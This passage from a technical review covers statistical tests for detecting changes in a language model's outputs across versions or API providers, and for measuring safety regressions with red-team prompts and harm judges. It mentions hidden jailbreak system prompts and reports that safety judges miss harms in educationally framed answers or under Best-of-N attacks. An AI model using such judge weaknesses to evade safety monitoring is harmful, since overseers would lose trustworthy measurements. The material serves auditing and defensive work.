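Nearest-neighbour tests don't need a bandwidth. Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026) propose one in *ASK-NN* that treats the two samples differently. For each output in a reference sample, such as the old version's, it finds the closest other output in the pooled data. It then counts how many of these neighbours also come from the reference sample. With 50 independent outputs per version and no real difference, each old output has 49 old and 50 new outputs as possible neighbours, so the expected count is 50 × 49/99, or about 25. A much higher count suggests that the old outputs cluster together.

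On simulated Gaussian data with 250 observations per sample, MMD with the median bandwidth was better at detecting shifts in the mean, while ASK-NN was better at detecting changes in variance. Zakharov and colleagues then used embeddings from a multilingual encoder to compare abstracts written by people with ones written by GPT-4. Most of the tests, including MMD, missed few differences at moderate sample sizes. On these embeddings, ASK-NN's threshold formula did not keep the false-alarm rate at the intended level, but shuffling the labels did. They didn't include a trained classifier, so the experiment doesn't show whether MMD or ASK-NN would beat a C2ST.

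Matched prompts would distort this test's count. The closest text to an answer about malware from the old version is often the new version's answer to the same prompt, which lowers the count whether or not the versions differ. A developer would need to exclude those pairs and shuffle labels within prompts.

### Detecting a difference from a handful of texts

In some published results, kernel tests on embeddings appear to need very few samples. *Charting the Parrot's Song* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2025) used samples of 4 to 24 images. Its MMD test could distinguish one handwritten digit from another with 95% power using five or six images of each, and AI-generated art from human art using seven to ten. The paper tested at the 1% level, where a permutation test needs at least five observations per group to reject at all, so these sample sizes are close to the minimum.

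A follow-up paper, *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026), includes a comparison of patent abstracts from different technical fields, again at the 1% level. Reaching 95% power took 7 abstracts per field for chemistry versus electricity, and between 8 and 15 for the other two pairs of fields.

These differences were very large. MMD² ranged from 0.37 to 0.72 for the patent fields, compared with 0.051 in the earlier example of a version that never complies and one that complies 16% of the time. That example used the label-match kernel, a different one, but both kernels score similarity between 0 and 1, so the values are roughly comparable. In the art results, MMD² averaged 0.84 between human art and images from Stable Diffusion, but was 0.027 between Impressionism and Realism. The difference between two versions of the same chatbot may well be closer in size to the difference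 between those two schools of painting.

With differences this large, the bandwidth hardly matters. For the digits 0 and 7, with five images of each, halving or doubling the median bandwidth kept the power between 0.68 and 0.75. A linear kernel, which compares only the average embeddings, reached 0.86. The choice of representation mattered far more, as the power for three pairs of digits shows:

| Digits | Raw pixels, 6 images each | Embedding, 6 images each | Raw pixels, 10 images each | Embedding, 10 images each |
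|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| 4 and 9 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 1.00 |

Mukherjee and Chang had trained the encoder on tens of thousands of labelled digits to recognise exactly these classes, which it did with 99.1% accuracy. It had therefore largely learned to tell a 4 from a 9 before the test began. The patent experiment is a better guide for text because it used a general-purpose encoder, although whole technical fields are much easier to tell apart than two versions of a model.

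Mukherjee and Chang also argue that different works will almost never get the same embedding, because a vector of 1,024 numbers has more than 10^5000 possible values. That answers the objection that different texts could have identical embeddings, but the vectors for the plain and leaking refusals may still be too similar for a test to detect the difference from 50 outputs.

### The same embedding for both tests

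A kernel test is attractive partly because it can compare two samples without training any model on them. When the test uses embeddings, however, it still depends on a learned model, the encoder, whose training determined which differences between texts produce large distances. In the digit experiment, the encoder was a classifier with its last layer removed.

A simple classifier can use the same vectors. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) trained logistic regression, a support vector machine and a random forest on embeddings from MiniLM, a small sentence encoder, to separate human text from model text. The support vector machine scored 0.992 on text from Llama 2 13B, where 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing, but its score fell to 0.818 on text from Llama 3.1 8B. Detecting any sign of machine authorship is easier than detecting a change between two versions of one model.

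A fair comparison of an adaptive kernel test and a simple classifier would embed all 100 outputs once, give both methods the same vectors, and shuffle the labels within prompts for both. Xu and colleagues gave their two tests different features, and neither the ASK-NN study nor the patent-abstract study included a trained classifier. A developer who wants to try several encoders can put kernels from all of them into MMDAgg, which corrects for the number of kernels tried.

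The better test on shared vectors depends partly on how the encoder represents the change. If a leaked step shifts many features slightly, a kernel on the overall distance can add up these small shifts without any training. If it shifts only one feature out of 768, the earlier calculation applies, and a classifier that finds that feature can outperform a kernel that weights all features equally.

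## Detecting a changed model from its outputs

Researchers who audit commercial APIs face almost the same problem as the developer comparing two model versions. They have outputs from a model they trust and outputs from a service that claims to run it, and want to know whether the two distributions match. Their experiments are the closest evidence on comparing model versions, although they mostly study cheaper copies of a model rather than safety updates.

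### A string-kernel test on quantised and fine-tuned models

Gao and colleagues made known changes to open models and measured how often a kernel test detected them. One change was quantisation, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits than the original 32 so that it needs fewer computing resources. Another was a watermark, which biases the model's word choices so that software can recognise its text.

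Each test used 25 prompts. Each prompt contained a random 100-character string from Wikipedia, in one of five languages, and an instruction to continue the paragraph. The models sampled at temperature 1 and generated at most 50 tokens. Gao and colleagues compared the Hamming, substring and exact-match kernels with two classical tests that count identical outputs.

The Hamming kernel did best, with a median power of 77.4% at an average of 10 outputs per prompt. With 25 prompts, that is about 250 outputs per model, five times as many as our developer has. When Gao and colleagues kept 10 outputs per prompt but used fewer prompts, power fell.

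The median also hides a wide range. The table gives the Hamming test's power with 250 outputs per model.

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.43 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
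| Phi-3 Mini | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.24 |

These figures come from comparing tokens. Many APIs return only text, so an auditor has to compare characters, which is harder. For Llama-3 8B with 8-bit weights, comparing characters instead of tokens lowered the test's power from 0.79 to 0.30, and raising it to 0.96 took 1,250 outputs per model.

With 250 outputs, the Hamming kernel test had low power to detect 16-bit weights, the mildest change. Its power rose only slowly with more outputs, while other tests eventually reached perfect power. The models' outputs may differ in how tokens combine, which the Hamming kernel can't detect.

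Fine-tuning is closer to what a developer does between versions. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples with a very small learning rate. After one pass through the data (42 training steps), the test had more than 50% power. This held even when the training examples were code and the test prompts were still Wikipedia fragments, so light training on one kind of task can detectably change outputs on another.

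They then audited 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Llama models in summer 2024, and flagged 11. They flagged an endpoint only if its outputs differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit model. Each verdict was an average over ten tests, which required more outputs than a single test, but each audit still cost less than a dollar.

The experiments show that the choice of kernel matters a great deal on real model outputs, but none of the baselines was a trained classifier, so they do not show whether a kernel test beats a C2ST.

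### Trained classifiers on quantised models

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, made two 8-bit versions of each of four models and trained classifiers to separate the original model's text from the quantised model's. Each classifier learned from 10,000 texts per version, with another 1,000 per version held out. Using four kinds of text encoder gave 32 accuracies, all between 48.7% and 51.65%. In earlier work that they cite, the same kind of classifier was about 98% accurate at telling different models apart, and about 80% accurate for larger and smaller models from one series.

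An accuracy just above 50% can still be significant if the held-out sample is large enough. With 2,000 held-out texts, the threshold at the 5% level is 51.9%, so none of the 32 classifiers would have rejected the null hypothesis. A classifier with a true accuracy of 53% would have exceeded the threshold about 84% of the time. If the true accuracy were 51%, the test would need roughly 15,500 held-out texts to reach 80% power.

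These results come from a study that differs from Gao and colleagues' in almost every respect, so comparing the two doesn't show that kernels succeed where classifiers fail.

| | Gao and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 4-, 8- and 16-bit weights, watermarks, fine-tuning | Two 8-bit formats |
| Prompts | 25 Wikipedia fragments, about 10 outputs each | Prompts from a chat dataset |
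| Temperature | 1 | 0.6 |
| Outputs per version | 250, all used for testing | 10,000 for training, 1,000 for testing |
| Method knows which prompt each output answers | Yes | No |

Three models appear in both studies with 8-bit weights. On Gemma-2 9B the kernel test had a power of 0.06 and on Mistral 7B 0.30, so it mostly failed there too. Only the 70B Llama model shows the contrast, with a power of 1.00 for the kernel test and classifiers that did no better than guessing. (Cai and colleagues' text and table disagree on whether this was Llama 3 or 3.1, but the kernel test had full power on both.)

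Cai and colleagues also ran the Hamming test. Its power to detect 8-bit weights stayed below 0.2 on smaller models. Its power was higher on larger models, but fell to about the false-alarm rate when only 20% of the outputs came from the quantised model.

The last row of the table may explain much of the contrast on the 70B model. Suppose the old version starts 70% of its answers to one prompt with "The" and the new version only 30%, while on another prompt the shares are reversed. Across the two prompts, "The" is equally common in both versions, so a classifier given only the answers can't beat 50% accuracy. If it were also given the prompt, it would be right 70% of the time. Quantisation adds small errors throughout a model, so it could plausibly push the outputs in a different direction on each prompt.

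A classifier could detect a changed model even if it were only slightly better than chance at telling the two versions' outputs apart. If it needed no training on the samples, an accuracy of about 56% would give a test on 250 outputs per version 80% power.

### Ranking each output among answers to the same prompt

A later test offers more direct evidence on the value of knowing the prompt. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compare each output only with other answers to its own prompt, as follows:

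1. For each of 100 prompts, collect one output from the suspect service and 100 from a trusted copy of the model.
2. Score each output with the trusted copy. At every token, the copy ranks its whole vocabulary from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that the output actually contains.
3. Find where the suspect output's score falls among the 100 trusted scores for the same prompt, as a fraction between 0 and 1.
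4. If the models are the same, these 100 fractions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A standard test of uniformity checks whether they are.

Zhu and colleagues compared the rank test with a Hamming test that made the same number of calls to the suspect service, using 10 prompts with 10 outputs each. As a control, they also pooled the rank test's scores across prompts and compared the two pools. For each change, they varied the share of outputs that came from the altered model and averaged the power over all shares from 0 to 1.

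| Change | Rank test | Hamming MMD | Pooled scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.017 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.474 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.330 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 | 0.005 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.006 |
| Gemma-2 9B, hidden jailbreak prompt | 0.888 | 0.757 | 0.867 |
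| Mistral 7B, hidden jailbreak prompt | 0.895 | 0.802 | 0.873 |

Pooling the scores greatly reduced the test's power to detect quantisation, but barely affected its power to detect a hidden prompt that tells the model to ignore its rules. That fits the explanation above, since a jailbreak prompt probably shifts the answers in a similar way whatever the question. Part of the loss arose because the pooled test's threshold was too strict, as its false alarm rate of at most 0.4% shows.

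The rank test beat the Hamming test in six of these eight rows and in the fine-tuning experiments. It needs the trusted model's token probabilities, which an outside auditor has only for open models but a developer has for the old version. The developer would also need 100 old outputs for each prompt, but these take little work to collect if nobody has to read them.

Zhu and colleagues left out trained classifiers because Cai and colleagues had reported that such classifiers fail on quantised models, although that one result doesn't settle the comparison.

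### Ten prompts with five outputs each

The developer could divide the 50 outputs allowed per version among 10 prompts, with 5 outputs for each. Gao and colleagues' kernel then counts only pairs of outputs that answer the same prompt. Each prompt has 10 such pairs within each version and 25 between the versions, so the test uses 100 of the 1,225 possible pairs within each version and 250 of the 2,500 between them.

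The labels should be shuffled separately for each prompt. There are 252 ways to choose which 5 of a prompt's 10 outputs count as old, so 10 prompts allow about 10²⁴ relabellings, enough that the smallest possible p-value is not a concern. Gao and colleagues' permutation procedure shuffles the whole pool instead. That is valid in their formal setup, where every output gets a prompt drawn at random. In this design it would reduce power, because it creates groups with unequal numbers of outputs per prompt, while the real samples always have equal numbers.

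Using only same-prompt pairs can help or hurt, depending on how the change is spread over the prompts. Suppose 10 outputs are compliances and the rest are refusals. The table gives exact p-values for the label-match kernel when the developer shuffles within prompts.

| Where the 10 compliances fall | Same-prompt pairs only | All pairs |
|---|---|---|
| New version: 1 on each of 10 prompts | 1.00 | 0.002 |
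| New version: 2 on each of 5 prompts | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| New version: 5 on each of 2 prompts | 0.00006 | 0.00003 |
| New version: 5 on one prompt; old version: 5 on another | 0.00006 | 1.00 |

The same-prompt kernel adds up the size of the gap on each prompt, so it ignores whether the gaps are all in the same direction. In the top row, each prompt has a single compliance, and the statistic is the same whichever version produced it, so every relabelling gives the same total and the test can't reject. With all pairs, the test amounts to comparing the total number of compliances, so ten small increases are easy to detect but opposite changes cancel out.

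A developer who expects the new version to be slightly looser everywhere should therefore compare outputs across prompts, while one who worries about a few specific prompts should compare outputs within each prompt. An adaptive test such as MMDAgg could include a kernel for each comparison, provided outputs are only shuffled within prompts.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, measured the power of a design of exactly this size. They gave each model a task and several tools that could all do it, such as three calendar tools with different names, and recorded which one it called. Their kernel was 1 if two calls chose the same tool for the same task and 0 otherwise, and they shuffled labels within tasks. They compared all 630 pairs of 36 open models.

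With 10 tasks and 5 calls per task, the test separated 60% of the model pairs. With the same total number of calls split into 5 tasks and 10 calls each, it separated 67%. Doubling the calls per task to 10 while keeping 10 tasks raised the figure from 60% to 92%, but using 60 tasks with 5 calls each raised it only to 69%. A test that compares only outputs from the same prompt apparently needs several outputs per prompt before more prompts help much. These pairs were of different models, and two versions of one model would probably be harder to separate.

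*DistDNA* found a similar pattern when identifying which of 30 known models had produced 80 responses. Its accuracy was 92.4% with one response to each of 80 prompts and 99.8% with 16 responses to each of 5 prompts. This is partly because its distance includes each output's similarity to itself, which adds an error inversely proportional to the number of responses per prompt.

### Repeated answers and new prompts

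Sampling more outputs per prompt improves the estimate of behaviour on those prompts but not on others. Suppose the new version complies five times out of five on one prompt, the old version never does, and the two don't differ on the other nine prompts. The same-prompt test then gives a p-value of 2/252, or 0.008. The rejection is correct because the versions do differ on that prompt. But the developer has found a difference on only one prompt in ten, and the five compliances are not five separate pieces of evidence about how the new version would respond to an eleventh.

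A standard formula for clustered samples shows how much this matters. Let ρ be the correlation between two outputs to the same prompt in whether they comply. For estimating the compliance rate over all prompts of this kind, n outputs with R per prompt are worth about

n / (1 + (R − 1)ρ)

outputs to different prompts. With 50 outputs, 5 per prompt and ρ = 0.5, that is about 17. If the model always gives the same kind of answer to a given prompt, it is 10.

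To draw a conclusion about new prompts, the developer can treat each prompt as one observation. The test then uses a statistic that compares outputs across prompts, and flips the labels of all ten outputs for a prompt together. With ten prompts, this gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 relabellings. A change on only one prompt can't produce a rejection, but an increase on all ten gives a p-value of 0.002.

Outputs to the same prompt may also depend on each other because some services cache answers and reuse them for similar requests. If a service stores one answer in May and a different one in November, five requests in each month return five copies of that month's answer. A permutation test that treats these copies as independent gives a p-value of 0.008, even if the model never changed.

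### Different or adaptively chosen prompts

All of this assumes that both versions received the same prompts. If the red team attacked the old version with one set of prompts and the new version with another, the same-prompt kernel has no pairs between versions to compare. Shuffling within prompts also fails, because each prompt has outputs from only one version. A kernel that compares across prompts still gives a number, but the result has the same flaw as comparing success rates from different attacks.

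Adaptive attacks cause a subtler problem, because the red team picks its prompts by looking at the outputs. Suppose both versions comply with any given prompt 20% of the time. The red team tries 50 prompts on the old version, keeps the 10 that worked, and runs those on the new version, which complies on about 2. Swapping labels within prompts gives a p-value of about 0.008, so the update looks like a large safety improvement although nothing has changed. The test assumes that, if the versions are the same, each pair of outputs was equally likely to occur with the labels swapped, but the red team kept only the prompts where the old version complied.

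The remedy is to keep the prompts, discard the outputs the red team used to choose them, and sample both versions again. If the versions are identical, the fresh outputs are exchangeable within each prompt. The prompts still target the old version's weak points, so a new version that is equally weak elsewhere would look safer than it is. The red team could reduce this bias by searching for attacks on the new version too and pooling the two sets of prompts.

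In a multi-turn attack, each message depends on the previous reply, so two conversations soon have nothing in common except their goal, and the whole conversation has to be treated as one observation. If an automated attacker starts afresh each time and follows the same procedure against both versions, the developer can shuffle the version labels among whole conversations with the same goal. This doesn't work for a person who has practised on the old version, because they will attack the new one more skilfully. Instead, a coin toss can decide which version the person attacks first for each goal, without telling them which is which. Randomly swapping the two labels within each goal then gives a valid test even if the attacker improves along the way.

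### Changes outside the model's weights

A test can reject even when the model's weights have not changed, as Wang and colleagues showed with five small open models. They compared each model's outputs with and without a system message, the hidden instruction that a provider can place before the user's request, and kept the weights and sampling settings the same.

| Added system message | Hamming MMD | Rank test | MMD on embeddings | Tool choice |
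|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Customer-service prompt, about 50 tokens | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Total rejected | 67% | 53% | 20% | 7% |

An auditor who used the Hamming or rank test would have accused most of these honest providers of swapping the model. Wang and colleagues call the rejections false positives, which is correct if a rejection is taken to mean that the weights changed. But the system message may well have changed the outputs, and if it did, the tests correctly rejected the hypothesis that the output distributions were equal. The percentages are also rough, because they come from 15 decisions about models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

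To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, a developer should give both versions the same system prompt. To measure the whole update, the developer should test each version with its own system prompt, since a test that ignores a new prompt would miss part of the change. The tool-choice test is robust because it discards nearly everything the model writes, but it can therefore miss important changes. For example, a model could become much more willing to help with harmful requests and still choose the same calendar tool most often.

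Formatting can also distort a test's results. Zhu and colleagues found that the Hamming test rejected one provider's Mistral 7B every time, while the rank test rejected it 19% of the time. The provider's API had dropped the space at the start of each output, which shifted every character by one position. After the researchers restored the space, the Hamming test's rejection rate fell to 21%.

Sampling settings also affect the comparison. *DistDNA* found that lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 moved a model's responses about as far as switching to another model in the same family (0.975 against 0.943 on a scale from 0 to 1). A developer comparing two versions should use the same temperature, system prompt, output format and length limit for both, and preferably the same hardware and software.

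One monitoring system accepts this sensitivity and treats any change in behaviour as worth reporting. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe Stability Monitor, which sends an endpoint 800 requests at regular intervals and converts the first token of each answer into a vector. For each prompt, it computes the energy distance between the current vectors and an earlier baseline:

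2 × (average distance between samples) − (average distance within the baseline) − (average distance within the current sample)

This is the MMD formula with distances in place of similarities, and energy distance is an MMD with a particular kernel. The system adds up the distances over all prompts, shuffles labels within each prompt to get a p-value, and accumulates evidence over successive checks.

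In controlled trials, Stability Monitor detected changes of model family, model version, serving software and numerical precision at the next check, with no false alarms. It needed 18 checks, or 14,400 requests, to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. On live services, it detected a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, and the company confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed.

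First tokens take little compute to generate, and whether a response starts with "Sorry" or "Sure" might reveal a lot about refusals. But a test that uses only first tokens would miss a leak that comes after the usual refusal, as would a test whose encoder cuts texts short. Leshin and colleagues also didn't compare their test with a trained classifier.

### When reference data is plentiful

*DistDNA* compares a kernel distance with a trained classifier on the same responses, although it identifies known models rather than testing two samples. Given 80 responses from an unknown model and 115 candidates, picking the candidate with the smallest MMD was right 81% of the time. A support vector machine trained on the same kind of distances was right 90% of the time.

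Training helped here, but the classifier had 640 labelled responses from each of the 115 models. A developer with a long archive of earlier versions might build a similar classifier to recognise which old version a new one resembles. It wouldn't directly show whether a previously unseen version differs from the last one.

Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, use a simpler method without a kernel or classifier. They measure one feature of each text, such as its word count, its sentiment or its predictability under GPT-2, and compare the two samples with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whose statistic is the largest gap between the samples' cumulative distributions. Even with between 8,800 and 22,000 texts per model for most comparisons, some features, including a readability score, did not separate some pairs of models.

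With only 50 outputs per version, the test rejects at the 5% level when the gap reaches 0.28. The gap in predictability between two successive OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, was 0.365, which the test would often detect at this sample size. The gap between text-curie-001 and text-davinci-003 was 0.183, which it would usually miss. Dima and colleagues generated their texts from the same few requests for reviews, news stories and tweets. A developer using varied red-team prompts would see more variation within each version, and might need a larger gap to detect a change.

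## Whether the test finds differences that matter for safety

A two-sample test doesn't distinguish a harmless change from a dangerous one. In the previous section's experiments, a kernel test often detected 42 steps of fine-tuning on unrelated code, and some tests rejected the null hypothesis after someone added a system message containing a single space. An update that makes a chatbot open its refusals with "I'm sorry" instead of "Sorry" changes most of a red-team sample without changing the risk. The risk changes a great deal if an update makes the chatbot give working attack instructions on one prompt in fifty, but 98% of the outputs may look the same as before.

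In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar ran a broad permutation test on output similarities after altering the conditions in ways that should or shouldn't affect the answers. They reported the area under the curve (AUC), here the probability that an alteration that should matter gets a smaller p-value than one that shouldn't. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.65 for Mistral 7B, 0.56 for Phi-3 Mini and 0.43 for MagicPrompt. A small p-value is evidently a poor guide to whether a change is important, though the test may not be at fault, because a model that reacts to irrelevant wording does produce different outputs.

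### Rare failures in small samples

Suppose the old version fails on 1% of red-team prompts and the new one on 5%. In 50 independent outputs from each, the expected number of failures is 0.5 for the old version and 2.5 for the new one. Fisher's exact test holds the total number of failures fixed and calculates how often randomly reassigning the outputs to the two versions would divide the failures at least as unevenly, so it is the permutation test on the failure count.

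| Failures, old and new | Two-sided p-value | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 | 0.117 | 0.059 |
| 0 and 5 | 0.056 | 0.028 |
| 0 and 6 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| 1 and 7 | 0.059 | 0.030 |
| 1 and 8 | 0.031 | 0.015 |

The two-sided test can detect a difference only if a version that averages 2.5 failures produces at least six. Its power is about 2.4%, which is below the permitted false-alarm rate of 5%, although the actual false-alarm rate is also far below 5% with so few failures. The one-sided test, which looks only for an increase, has a power of about 6.7%. Both tests will therefore almost always miss a fivefold increase in failures.

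By the usual approximation, the one-sided test would need about 220 outputs per version for 80% power. Detecting smaller changes takes far more. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes 3,679 prompts per model, and that HarmBench, a widely used set of 400 adversarial prompts, has 18.7% power to detect that fall. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of whether computer-use agents leak private information, reports that 50 cases per group gave 80% power only for differences of about 17 percentage points or more.

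The developer can increase the test's power by measuring the old version's failure rate on a much larger sample. If that rate is known to be 1% on prompts of this kind, three failures among 50 new outputs are enough to reject the null hypothesis, since the old version would produce at least that many only 1.4% of the time. Power then rises from 6.7% to 46% without any more outputs from the new version. This works only if someone can check thousands of old outputs for failures, which usually requires an automatic scorer.

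A test on full texts has a harder task because the outputs aren't labelled as failures or successes. A C2ST trained on 25 of the new outputs has no failures in its training data 28% of the time. A kernel test uses all 50 new outputs, but two or three unusual texts barely change the average similarities. The kernel tests on music embeddings usually missed a similarly rare change, even with 780 items per sample.

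### A ceiling on the power of any test

The total variation distance between the two versions' output distributions also limits what any test can detect, whatever statistic it uses. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any set of outputs. It is 0 if the versions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same output. If the versions above differ only in how often they fail, the distance is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04.

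The distance d is also the smallest share of the old version's outputs that one would have to replace to get the new version's distribution. This gives a short derivation of the limit:

1. Draw both samples from the old version. A test at level α rejects with probability at most α.
2. Turn the second sample into one from the new version by replacing each output with probability d.
3. The test can reject the resulting data only if it would have rejected the original data or if at least one output was replaced.
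4. With n outputs, the probability of at least one replacement is 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ, which is at most nd.

Therefore

power ≤ α + 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ ≤ α + nd

With a distance of 0.01, 20 outputs per version and a 5% level, power can't exceed 0.05 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.25. Under the tighter bound, the limit is 0.23, and any test needs at least 138 outputs per version to reach 80% power. Adding outputs from the old version doesn't raise the limit, because the derivation counts only replacements in the new sample. With matched prompts, the simple bound holds with d as the average distance over the prompts.

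The ceiling may be much higher than the power of any real test. For failure rates of 1% and 5% and 50 outputs per version, the ceiling is 0.92, while the power of the one-sided count is 0.067. This is partly because the old version sometimes fails too, so a failure doesn't prove that anything changed. The distance also counts harmless differences. A new opening phrase in every refusal can bring the distance close to 1, but a test that rejects because of the phrase has not detected the failures.

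### Prompts that make failures more common

For rare failures, better prompts can help far more than switching between a kernel and a classifier. If a harder set of prompts raises both failure rates fivefold, to 5% and 25%, the one-sided test on 50 outputs per version has a power of about 85%. On the original prompts the power is 6.7%, and no choice of kernel would raise it to 85%. The developer has to collect fresh outputs from both versions after the red team has chosen the prompts. The comparison applies only to the harder prompts, which may exaggerate or hide the difference in ordinary use.

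Developers with access to a model's token probabilities can also estimate each version's failure rate directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, which generates answers from a second model that produces harmful text more often, then weights each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the second. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, but periodically shifts more of the sampling to half-finished answers that seem more likely to end in the failure.

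These methods estimate the rate of a harm that the developer has already defined. Their sampling deliberately favours failures, so the resulting texts can't be used as ordinary samples from the two versions in a two-sample test. Extrapolating to other queries is also a problem. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier work that measures how often each query produces the behaviour under repeated sampling, then uses extreme value theory to forecast the risk at deployment scale.

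### Comparing harm scores

If the developer knows which harm to look for, a permutation test can compare the two versions' average harm scores. It can use all 50 outputs from each version, because the scorer doesn't need to be trained on any of them. If the average rises by half a standard deviation, a one-sided test at this sample size has about 80% power. A graded score can also detect a drift towards partial compliance before any output counts as a full failure.

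This is a kernel test with a single feature. Let h(x) be the harm score of output x, and take the kernel

k(x, y) = h(x) · h(y)

The MMD is then the absolute difference between the two average scores, as in the logit test, except that the logit test has to learn its scoring function from the samples.

Comparing averages can miss a change in the worst outputs. If every old output scores 0.1, while 90% of the new ones score 0 and the rest score 1, both averages are 0.1. A Gaussian kernel applied to the scores would detect the change. But no kernel on the scores can detect a harm that the scorer does not measure. If a toxicity scorer gives polite instructions for an attack the same score as a polite refusal, the test cannot distinguish them.

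The scorer's mistakes also reduce power. Suppose it catches 80% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of harmless outputs. True failure rates of 1% and 5% then become flagged rates of 5.75% and 8.75%. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 3, and both rates now include many false flags. The sample needed for 80% power rises from about 220 to 920 outputs per version. Even a judge's inconsistency can matter at this scale. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) gives 5% as a typical rate at which Claude or Gemini judges change their verdict when rerun on the same item.

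A safety judge whose errors depend on writing style can make two equally dangerous versions look different, though errors that affect both versions equally don't cause false alarms. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) found that changing the style of outputs could raise a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points. Suppose both versions give harmful answers to half of a set of difficult prompts, but the judge misses 10% of the old version's harmful answers and 34% of the new version's. The measured harm rates are then 45% and 33%. With 300 outputs per version, the test would usually report a statistically significant safety improvement.

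In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), 63 of the 76 harms the grader missed were in answers with an educational or explanatory framing. A new version that explains things more patiently could therefore look safer than it is. The attack used can also distort the scores. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against 6,442 human-verified examples and found them only slightly better than chance on average. Best-of-N, an attack that tries variations of a prompt until one succeeds, mostly exploited judges' false positives.

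A small set of human labels can correct for some of the judge's errors. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) combines a large set of judge verdicts with a smaller human-labelled set to test whether a model's rate of unsafe responses exceeds a limit. A comparison of two versions needs human labels for outputs from both, since the judge's error rates may differ between them.

### Testing as the outputs arrive

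An ordinary test has a higher false-alarm rate if a developer gets an inconclusive result from 50 outputs, then collects 50 more and tests again. For a statistic that follows a normal distribution, testing at the 5% level after each of five equal batches gives a false alarm about 14% of the time. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) illustrates the problem with a medical trial that adds participants after an inconclusive first result.

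The behavioural shift audit by Richter and colleagues avoids this problem by turning the test into a series of bets. It starts with a wealth of 1. For each prompt, it computes the harm scores b and b′ of the old and new outputs and multiplies its wealth by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

Here φ is a small neural network trained only on earlier batches, and ε is a tolerance that can be zero. The network's outputs are between −½ and ½, so the factor is positive. With zero tolerance and identical versions, the factor averages 1 whatever the network has learned, so no betting strategy increases the wealth on average. By Ville's inequality, the wealth then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The developer can therefore check after every batch and stop as soon as the wealth reaches 20, with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%.

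Suppose the network has learned to output 0.2 for low harm scores and −0.2 for high ones. A prompt on which only the new version is harmful multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and one on which only the old version is harmful multiplies it by 0.6. Nine prompts of the first kind and none of the second are enough to raise the wealth above 20. But with failure rates of 1% and 5%, most prompts leave the wealth unchanged. Even with the best possible bets, reaching 20 would take roughly 200 prompts on average, and a network that starts untrained needs more.

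The tolerance lets a developer ignore small changes. Richter and colleagues define the distance between versions as the largest difference in average φ that any permitted network can produce. MMD is similarly defined as the largest gap in means, but with kernel functions instead of neural networks. If the distance is at most ε, the average factor is at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which never exceeds 1, so the false-alarm guarantee still holds.

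In their toxicity experiments, they removed the safety training from three models by fine-tuning on unsafe answers and saved ten checkpoints of each. With up to 2,000 prompts in batches of 100, the test detected even the Llama 3 checkpoints closest to the original almost 80% of the time. Larger changes needed fewer prompts. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of unrelated tasks and found that all five versions had become more toxic. The most toxic, trained on tasks that included describing code and detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a model deliberately tuned to refuse less.

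For translation, the tolerance was the distance between Llama 3 with a plain prompt and the same model with worked examples in the prompt. The test compared Llama 3 with Aya 23, a multilingual model that translated much better, and detected the difference in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts. With larger versions of both models, worked examples improved Llama's translations so much that the tolerance became eight times as large, and the test found no difference in ten runs of up to 600 prompts. A tolerance based on some other acceptable change can therefore permit the change that the auditor cares about.

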